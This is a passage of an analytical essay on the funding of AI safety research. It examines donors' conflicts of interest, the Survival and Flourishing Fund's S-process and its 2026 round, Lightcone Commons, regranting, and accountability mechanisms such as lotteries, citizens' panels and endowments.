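The new donors are also more closely tied to the companies under scrutiny than Tuna, Moskovitz or Tallinn are. The OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI, and an OpenAI co-founder, Wojciech Zaremba, runs its AI resilience team. If a grantee's findings reduced OpenAI's value by 1%, the foundation would lose about $1.7 billion, nearly seven times what Manifund expects it to give to AI safety in 2026. Its staff may never think about this, but a researcher deciding what to propose probably will. On the other hand, the foundation can order OpenAI to change, which Coefficient Giving cannot, so if it takes criticism seriously, it could do more in response than any outside donor.

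Giving away shares would reduce the Anthropic founders' financial conflict without removing their power. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company that the founders control has 50.1% of the votes on most matters put to shareholders. A founder can keep a say in how that company votes while holding only 2% of the ordinary shares they had at the listing. The founders do not have complete control, because a separate trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, can elect most of Anthropic's board. But a founder who had given away nearly all of their shares could still help run the company that a grantee was investigating.

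The Public Benefit Fund is not independent of Anthropic. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) describes it as a wholly owned limited liability company, and says the company chose that form over a charity so that it could switch between kinds of giving. Anthropic has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political gifts, which is a useful limit, but its board decides whether to put in more shares as the company grows.

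These conflicts differ by donor, so wealth from Anthropic could pay for an investigation of OpenAI, and the OpenAI Foundation could pay for an investigation of Anthropic. After the Hugging Face breach, for example, OpenAI would have found it harder to dismiss Redwood as dependent on OpenAI if Anthropic's employees had paid for Redwood's work, though it could have accused Redwood of serving a rival. Neither source looks likely to fund a group that wants to stop both companies from building more powerful models. That group would still need Tallinn, Astralis or another donor with less to lose.

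Anthropic's employees may be the most varied of the new donors because there are about 5,300 of them. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs a charity for wild animals, told Pollard that effective altruists had learned not to depend heavily on one funder, and that he saw an important role for mid-sized donors. A thousand employees who each chose a project would make many more separate decisions than one new foundation. They would also worsen the unilateralist's curse, unless most of them made small grants or chose projects that could do little harm.

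### Government money

Government funding carries different risks from donor funding. A government can cut a programme after an election, as the National Science Foundation did with more than a thousand grants in 2025, but a fall in Anthropic's share price would not force it to make cuts. It also answers to legislatures and courts that do not depend on AI companies for money. A research group with both public and private funding would therefore be less likely to lose all its funding at once than a group with two donors from the same industry.

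The public programmes are still small and often narrow. AI Forge, the joint programme of DARPA and the National Science Foundation, would have to make more than 650 of its $1.5 million awards to match what Coefficient Giving expects to give in 2026. The latest call is open only to American universities, so a non-profit such as Redwood could not apply. DARPA is also a military agency, which might put off researchers who want to study the dangers of military AI.

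Britain's Alignment Project, a fund of more than £27 million, combines public money with contributions from Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business, Schmidt Sciences and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund. It has not published how much each one gave, so a British researcher who wins a grant to study OpenAI's models cannot work out how much of the money came from OpenAI.

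## Outside evaluators, published reasons and other checks a funder can adopt

Britain's Alignment Project could publish a short table showing researchers how much of its money comes from OpenAI, without a new donor or a new law. Funders can adopt many checks like this without anyone's permission, from asking for an expert's opinion to letting other people spend the money. To compare these checks, it helps to ask who receives an account of the funder's decisions, what those people can see, and what they can change.

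A donor who lets an outside reviewer block a grant gives up some power, but a reviewer whom the donor can overrule only gives advice. Advice can improve decisions, and a donor who ignores it in public may lose some reputation. But accountability in Bovens's sense includes consequences, and a donor who keeps the final say on every grant faces few of them.

### How the S-process works

The S-process is the most elaborate attempt in AI safety to bring outsiders into a donor's decisions. The S stands for "simulation", because the software lets the donor see what would happen under different choices of whom to rely on. As Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) describes it, a round goes roughly like this:

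1. For each application, every evaluator draws a curve showing how much good the next dollar would do at each level of funding. The curve usually falls as the applicant gets more money.
2. The software gives the evaluators turns. On each turn, it spends a little of one evaluator's share on whichever applicant that evaluator now values most, counting what the others have already given.
3. The evaluators vote on which applications to discuss, argue about them and revise their curves until the last meeting.
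4. The donor draws similar curves for the evaluators, which determine how much money each of them directs.
5. The donor can then adjust individual grants.

Suppose a donor has $600,000 for three applicants: a research lab, a policy group and a training course. Two evaluators, Ana and Ben, each allocate half of it in steps of $100,000. (The real steps are far smaller.) The table shows how much each evaluator values each successive $100,000.

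| | Lab | Policy group | Course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10, 8, 6, 4, 2 | 7, 5, 3, 1 | 0 |
| Ben | 9, 7, 5, 3, 1 | −4 each time | 6, 4, 2 |

Ana goes first and gives $100,000 to the lab. The lab's next $100,000 is worth 7 to Ben, more than the course's first, so he gives to the lab too. Ana then gives to the policy group (7) rather than the lab (6), and Ben gives to the course (6) rather than the lab (5). On their last turns, Ana gives to the lab again and Ben gives to the course again. The lab ends up with $300,000, the course with $200,000 and the policy group with $100,000.

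The policy group gets money even though Ben thinks it would do harm, because he can only withhold his own half. If the software had averaged the evaluators' values instead, the lab would have received $400,000, the course $200,000 and the policy group nothing. SFF chose this feature deliberately because it would rather fund projects that one evaluator is excited about than projects that nobody minds. An evaluator who strongly objects to a grant can have SFF mark it with an asterisk as a public disendorsement, though nobody did so in the second round of 2023.

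The donor still makes the final decision. If the donor relies entirely on Ana, the policy group gets $200,000 and the course gets nothing. Relying entirely on Ben reverses those amounts, even though neither evaluator has changed their mind. The donor can also make grants that the evaluators never endorsed, or larger ones than they wanted. In 2023 Tallinn gave $1 million to Max Tegmark's research group at MIT before the round had finished. The process then recommended $223,000, but the larger grant stood.

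The S-process is therefore quite a good way of advising a donor, but it gives nobody the power to refuse the donor anything. Staff at an ordinary foundation share a reputation, so they have reason to settle their disagreements before the donor hears about them. The donor learns more from SFF's evaluators because they compete for the donor's confidence and the software shows where they disagree.

### The 2026 round

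When the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) announced its 2026 round, Tallinn was the only donor, and the organisers expected the round's main part to distribute $14 million to $28 million. Moskovitz then joined as a second donor. SFF published the recommendations on 30 September and cut the total by about $1.4 million over the next two weeks. The total was then $63.13 million for 115 grants, according to Manifund.

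| Track | Evaluators | Estimate ($m) | Recommended ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 6 | 10–20 | 13.49 |
| Freedom | 3 | 2–4 | 31.22 |
| Fairness | 3 | 2–4 | 8.02 |
| Synthetic Mean Recommender | None | No estimate | 10.40 |
| Total | 12 | 14–28 | 63.13 |

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) often gives more than it expects to. It lists both an estimated range and a final total for eleven rounds from 2019 to 2024. The total exceeded the top of the range in eight of those rounds and never fell below the bottom. Only one total, in early 2023, was at least double the estimate.

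The split between tracks is harder to explain by habit. The Freedom Track, which looks for ways to keep AI from concentrating authority, got nearly eight times the top of its estimate and more than twice as much as the Main Track, so three evaluators directed half of the money. Donors set the total and the split only at the end, so even the evaluators had little idea how much any applicant would receive, as *SFF is very suboptimal* points out. The two donors can reasonably give more money to the evaluators who persuade them, but an applicant would have to ask the donors why one track grew and another didn't.

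*SFF is very suboptimal* is a long public complaint by one of the six Main Track evaluators, written before the donors had decided. SFF had told evaluators to expect 30 hours of work, but the required tasks took much longer. One task was to skim 150 to 200 applications in an hour. The writer read none in full, and says that colleagues often relied on AI summaries. One experienced colleague had entered curves implying that no applicant could make good use of more than $1.7 million, and changed some only after the writer objected. Someone who may have been that colleague replied that the figure made more sense in context, but endorsed the complaint. The writer also suspected that several evaluators had left the settings for matching pledges, which applicants can request, at their defaults. Even so, the writer guessed that SFF's grants probably achieve more than half of what a better system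 could with the same budget.

Ethan Ashkie, the chief executive of Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), answered in the comments that the number of proposals had risen from about 120 to about 200, but that evaluators had to form opinions on only 50 of them. He expected a shorter application form to attract more careless applications. He conceded that the software was not consistently good enough and promised to interview evaluators before changing it.

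Zvi Mowshowitz, who has been an SFF evaluator four times, thought the specific criticisms were valid. He wrote in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) that nobody could keep track of more than 200 applications and that the process "was clearly breaking down", though he still viewed SFF positively overall.

An evaluator with thirty hours for 200 applications has nine minutes for each, or 36 minutes if they review only 50. Thirty-six minutes may be enough to spot an obviously bad project or confirm what the evaluator already knows about a familiar one, but it is not enough to examine a new group's research plan. New groups are therefore the least likely to get a careful outside review, even though they need it most.

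The dispute also tested how freely outside evaluators can speak. One commenter could not recall a foundation's grantmaker ever publishing this kind of criticism of the foundation, and an employee would have risked far more than an outside evaluator by doing so. But another evaluator from the same round wrote that SFF had suggested not writing about the evaluator's greatest concern until September, when SFF would have a final policy. The evaluator agreed to wait.

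### The panel and the veto

During the round, SFC asked nine organisations for their opinions on 30 to 35 contested proposals. SFC at first mistakenly said that this panel had a veto, which would have transferred real power to it from the two donors. SFC later corrected the error, and the panel's role was only to advise.

SFC picked the panel from organisations that it had already recommended for funding or worked with. Three of the four members that agreed to be named, the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and the Foundation for American Innovation, were on SFF's list of recommended grants in late 2023. SFC particularly wanted groups active in the same areas as the applicants. Such groups know the work well, but they may compete with the applicants for money or attention and may want another grant from the same donors. The other five members are anonymous, so most outsiders cannot check them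 for conflicts of interest.

SFC has always held the veto. The company says it can object to a grant and decline to help with it, as part of what the Survival and Flourishing Fund calls SFC's "basic autonomy to act or not act". In 2026, SFC used this power against some grants that evaluators had recommended. Manifund quotes a September account in which Ashkie admits to "confusion and uncertainty, backlash from some Evaluators, delays in grant decisions".

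Some power moved in 2026, but to a company with a two-person board and Tallinn as its primary client. SFC could block an applicant the evaluators had chosen, which added an obstacle for applicants without giving them a new forum for appeal. A block did not bind the donors, who could still pay the applicant directly. SFC expects to consult the panel more often if AI causes more chaos, because more of the proposed grants would carry serious risks.

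### A withdrawn recommendation

On 3 October, three days after announcing its recommendations, SFF withdrew one of them. It said the grantee's public statements were "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF", and that the donors would not pay the rest of the money. The grantee had already received a smaller grant.

A donor has no duty to keep paying someone whose statements they find repugnant, and SFF did announce the decision and give a reason. Its timing is harder to defend. The Sigrid Rausing Trust, a British grantmaker, also cancelled grants over public statements, after the Hamas attacks of October 2023 and the war that followed. But according to its *Statement*, the Trust's grant agreements already banned glorifying violence and using inflammatory language. Grantees can read a rule like that before they speak and can argue afterwards that they did not break it,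 which is much easier than arguing about whether a statement fits a funder's values.

SFC says it does not want to work with people who spread messages advocating violence. Writing this into every grant agreement would take almost no effort and would reassure cautious grantees, who might otherwise avoid saying anything controversial, including about the donors.

### Shared evaluators and split costs

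Lightcone Commons, which Oliver Habryka launched in July 2026, uses the same turn-taking but opens it to many donors. Anyone who gives away at least $100,000 a year can join. According to Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy*, donors see every application and almost every evaluation before they commit any money, and they can leave at any time. They can follow the platform's evaluators, bring their own or pick projects themselves.

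When two donors want to fund the same project, they split the cost in proportion to what each is giving in that round. If one is giving $10 million and the other $5 million, the first pays $200,000 of a $300,000 project and the second pays $100,000. Habryka justifies the rule on the grounds that every donor would rather go last, because a project that someone else has paid for leaves them more money for the causes only they care about. The rule is simple enough for donors to check, but a donor could pay less for shared projects by giving less in that round.

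Lightcone Commons also fixes some of what evaluators disliked about SFF. Evaluators can ignore applications outside their own areas, and the form has four questions. They earn 2% of the money that donors allocate on their recommendations, while the platform takes 3%. On a $45 million round, the evaluators' share is $900,000, an average of $60,000 for each of the fifteen, which would pay for much more than 30 hours of each evaluator's time.

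Under this payment scheme, evaluators earn more if they persuade donors to give more, but they earn nothing for advising donors to keep their money this time or for telling the largest donor that their favourite idea is a bad one. Evaluators would be freer to disagree if the platform paid them a fixed fee.

The public sees less than the donors do. Lightcone Commons' *Apply for funding* tells applicants that donors can choose whether to publish their grants, and that evaluators can choose whether to publish their rankings and how far donors followed them. The launch post listed what each of the first donors had promised, but by 1 November the site gave amounts for only two of them, both funds rather than individuals.

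Lightcone Commons originally planned to distribute about $20 million in its first round and later expected about $45 million. It closed applications on 23 August and aimed to make recommendations two months later, whereas SFF took more than five months from its deadline to its announcement. By 1 November, Lightcone Commons had published no results, although one grantee, the prediction site Manifold Markets, had announced that it received $275,000. Later that month, Lightcone Commons posted a report on what the round had funded.

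To tell whether the evaluators changed anything, a reader would need to know how each donor ranked the projects before and after seeing the evaluations, which a list of grants doesn't show. If the rankings hardly moved, the evaluations were mostly a convenience for the donors. Publishing both rankings, with the donors' names removed if necessary, would also show which evaluators had the most influence.

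*Lightcone Commons*, the launch post, promises that donors keep full control of their money and that nobody restricts what evaluators may recommend. The platform is therefore also a source of advice, but it helps applicants by giving several donors the same advice, so if one refuses, another can pay. Similarly, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) lists grants that SFF's evaluators wanted but Tallinn's budget did not cover, so that other donors can fund them.

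### Regranting and public applications

In regranting, a donor gives someone else a budget and lets them choose the grants. This transfers power if the regranter can spend the money without asking the donor. SFF's Speculators come close to having that freedom. Each of the around 40 Speculators has a budget of roughly $400,000 to $500,000, and together they can commit about $20 million, up from $4 million when the scheme began. An applicant needs only one Speculator's approval, and most get the money within a month, compared with six to eight months for a full round. In April and May 2026, Speculators approved more than $8 million.

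Speculators' grants can stand even when the main evaluators later recommend less. In 2023 the training programme MATS received a Speculation Grant of $885,000. The grant stood although SFF's evaluators later recommended $48,000, and those of Lightspeed Grants, which ran alongside that round, recommended about $298,000. But Tallinn or an SFF adviser chooses the Speculators, so a Speculator who uses this power in a way the donor dislikes may soon lose it.

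Letting many people each approve grants on their own also creates a risk of the unilateralist's curse. If each of 40 Speculators had an independent 5% chance of wrongly backing a given harmful project, at least one would back it 87% of the time. The real figure must be much lower, because few of them look closely at any one application and SFC can decline to help. Still, the risk is a reason to give regranters small budgets and not let them fund the most dangerous kinds of work.

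Manifund is more open, since anyone can read the applications on its website. It made 144 grants worth about $6 million in 2025, an average of $42,000. SFF's average recommendation that year was about $390,000, and Coefficient Giving's average grant was about $1.8 million.

Public applications make it easier to detect rejections of good projects, which are the hardest funding mistakes to see. If nobody funds a project on Manifund, outsiders can still read its proposal years later. But applicants are less candid in public. They will not post a plan to test a company's security weaknesses where the company can read it, and few will disclose that a co-founder is about to leave. Anyone who comments on a rival's proposal also writes with an audience in mind. Public applications are therefore best suited to small projects with little confidential information.

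### Checks that other funders use

The remaining checks are more common outside AI safety. Only the last four in the table can take a decision away from the donor.

| Device | Who receives the account | What they can see | What they can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published reasons | Anyone | Whatever the funder writes | Nothing directly |
| Independent evaluation | The evaluators, then their readers | Grant files, if the funder opens them | Nothing, unless the funder has promised to act on the findings |
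| Anonymous survey of grantees | The funder, or a firm that runs the survey | Grantees' opinions | Nothing directly |
| Outside majority on the board | The directors | Nearly everything | Grants from money the foundation already holds |
| Lottery | Applicants | The rules and the draw | Nobody can overrule the draw |
| Participatory grantmaking | A panel of people whom the decisions affect | Whatever the panel asks for | Who gets the panel's budget |
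| Endowment | The grantee's own board | The grantee's work | How the grantee spends the money |

### Reasons and evaluations

SFF publishes the purpose of each grant, but the entry is usually just "General Support". A more useful entry would include a forecast, the main objection to the grant and whether anyone on the staff disagreed. For example, a programme officer might write in 2026 that a new testing method has a 40% chance of being in use at two large AI companies by 2029. Anyone could check the forecast in 2029. After a few dozen forecasts, outsiders could tell whether the officer was well calibrated without deciding whether each grant was worthwhile.

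Funders have decent arguments against publishing their reasons for grants. Karnofsky feared that staff would start to prefer grants that are easy to explain, and Moskovitz found that each new fact gave his critics another point of attack. An embarrassing forecast could also hurt a grantee trying to raise money elsewhere. Delaying publication would address much of this. A funder could write down its reasons when it makes a grant, give a copy to an outside body so that nobody can quietly edit them, and publish them three years later, when the grantee's next fundraising round would usually be over.

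Reasons for rejection matter more to applicants, and a funder can publish them as totals. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, runs a grant programme that received 654 applications in 2025 and funded 42. *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) says that many of the other 612 applicants had great ideas. The programme rejected some because it could not examine their projects in enough depth, had complicated conflicts of interest or ran out of money, and others because they did not match its approach.

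That is unusually frank, but it omits the number in each group. Coefficient Giving could publish these counts each year without identifying any applicants. A separate line for projects that its staff liked but its donors would not support would let outsiders see how much the donors' preferences restrict funding for the field.

An independent evaluation goes further because someone other than the funder chooses what to examine. RAND's evaluation of the Gates Foundation's teacher programme is the model, since RAND published results that were unfavourable to the foundation. A similar study of AI safety grants would need access to both rejected and successful applications, and to the staff's predictions at the time. The evaluators should pick the grants themselves, be paid in advance and publish without the funder's approval. Spending 1% of Coefficient Giving's expected AI giving for 2026 on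 this would provide $10 million for the year, which is more than the evaluators could sensibly use at first.

Finding independent evaluators would be harder than paying them, because few people have experience making AI safety grants, and many of them work for Coefficient Giving or might want to. A team of two statisticians from medical research and one AI researcher with a permanent university post would be more independent than three people from inside the field, because its members would not need grants from the funder. They would, however, miss some technical points.

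Grantee surveys are cheaper but less revealing. They are a better check when another organisation collects and publishes the answers, because a funder that runs its own survey can withhold bad results. The survey would also have to include rejected applicants.

### When power really moves

In 2024 Australia moved approval of most Australian Research Council grants from the education minister to a new board, to protect researchers from political vetoes. Decisions on some important schemes then took up to six months longer, according to Times Higher Education's *Grant delays feared as ARC ramps up ‘due diligence’* (2026). The board may not have caused the delays, since officials had also taken on security checks that took longer than they expected.

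The Australian minister kept a veto over some grants, and by May 2026 had used it without explaining why. *Grant vetoes add to delays and confusion for Australian research* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that hundreds of academics learned the results of one scheme six months after a committee had picked the winners. Anyone who reads a donor's promise to hand over decisions should check whether the donor keeps a similar power for exceptional cases, because that power will matter when the donor and the outsiders disagree.

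Adding outside directors is the most conventional way to share power. For years the Gates Foundation's trustees were its two founders and Warren Buffett. It added outside trustees in 2022, after Buffett had resigned and the founders had divorced. At Good Ventures, a majority of outside directors could use money already in the foundation to approve a grant that Tuna and Moskovitz disliked. The couple cannot legally take that money back, but the directors could not make them give more. Moskovitz argues that his board seat matters less than the lack of other donors. He is right about the money he has yet to give, but outside directors would still control what he had already given. The couple would also have to let someone else choose the directors, because they would probably choose friends who agree with them.

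An outside body also has to last. Four AI companies and several philanthropists, including Tallinn, set up the AI Safety Fund in late 2023 with more than $10 million, and the independent Meridian Institute ran it. In June 2025 the institute announced it was winding down. The Frontier Model Forum, the four companies' own association, lists the fund's newer grantees in its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

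### Lotteries and citizens' panels

Funders including Germany's Volkswagen Foundation and the British Academy have copied New Zealand's health research lottery. Reviewers make a shortlist and winners are drawn from it at random, so the donor cannot favour a friend in the draw, and applicants who lose the draw know that nobody judged their work to be worse than a winner's. But reviewers still control the shortlist, and a lottery makes no sense for a project as large as Resolution because there are no comparable projects to include in the draw.

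For AI safety, the main attraction may be what a lottery would teach the funder. Suppose that 84 applicants deserve funding and a funder can afford 42. It draws the winners at random, so the two groups should be about equally good to begin with. Three years later, 50% of the winners and 25% of the losers are still working on AI safety. The gap is 25 percentage points, with a standard error of

√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 42 + 0.25 × 0.75 ÷ 42) ≈ 0.10

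or ten points. A gap two and a half times its standard error is unlikely to be luck, so the funder would have good evidence that its grants kept people in the field. If there were no gap because the losers had found money elsewhere, that would be worth knowing too. The field rarely gets a comparison group this good. A lottery for small career grants would supply one every year.

Participatory grantmaking lets people affected by funding decisions make those decisions, and it addresses the democratic objection more directly than the other checks described here. In 2024 Marlene Engelhorn, an Austrian heiress, let a council of 50 residents give away €25 million of her money. The organisers chose the members to reflect the Austrian population, and Engelhorn kept no veto. The council divided the money among 77 organisations.

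Engelhorn's council would be harder to copy in AI safety. Fifty residents can judge whether a town needs a women's shelter, but they would struggle to compare two methods for detecting deception in a language model. They would rely on whoever briefed them, and the best-qualified briefers mostly receive money from the same few donors. A panel might do better with broader questions, such as how to divide a budget between technical research, preparing for accidents and campaigns to slow AI development. Specialists could then choose the grants within each part. If Coefficient Giving set aside 5% of its expected AI giving for this, the panel would have $50 million, roughly twice what Engelhorn's council gave away. Recruiting and informing the members would also take months, a serious drawback when AI is changing so fast.

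### Endowments

A grantee with a large enough endowment doesn't have to ask for renewal. If a research group can safely spend 4% of its capital each year, it needs $125 million to support an annual budget of $5 million. Endowing eight such groups would take Coefficient Giving's whole AI budget for 2026. Redwood Research, with an annual budget of about $35 million, would need $875 million.

Paying several years in advance is more realistic. Five years of a $5 million annual budget costs $25 million, and a group that already has the money can publish a harsh assessment of Coefficient Giving in the second year without worrying about funding for the third. Paying in advance also protects the group if AI share prices fall, since donors might then not keep a promise of future grants. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose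 around 80% of their value within two years, and suspects that Tallinn's and Moskovitz's fortunes are heavily exposed to AI. One commenter got an estimate of 10% from Claude but would have guessed higher.

A donor who endows a group gives up the power to stop paying, and nobody else necessarily gains it. If the group has a weak board, it could produce nothing of value for years without answering to anyone, and the accountability gap would have moved from the funder to the grantee. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute avoids this with long appointments that end in a strict outside review. An AI safety funder could do the same by paying for five years at the start and agreeing to let a panel it does not control decide on the next five.
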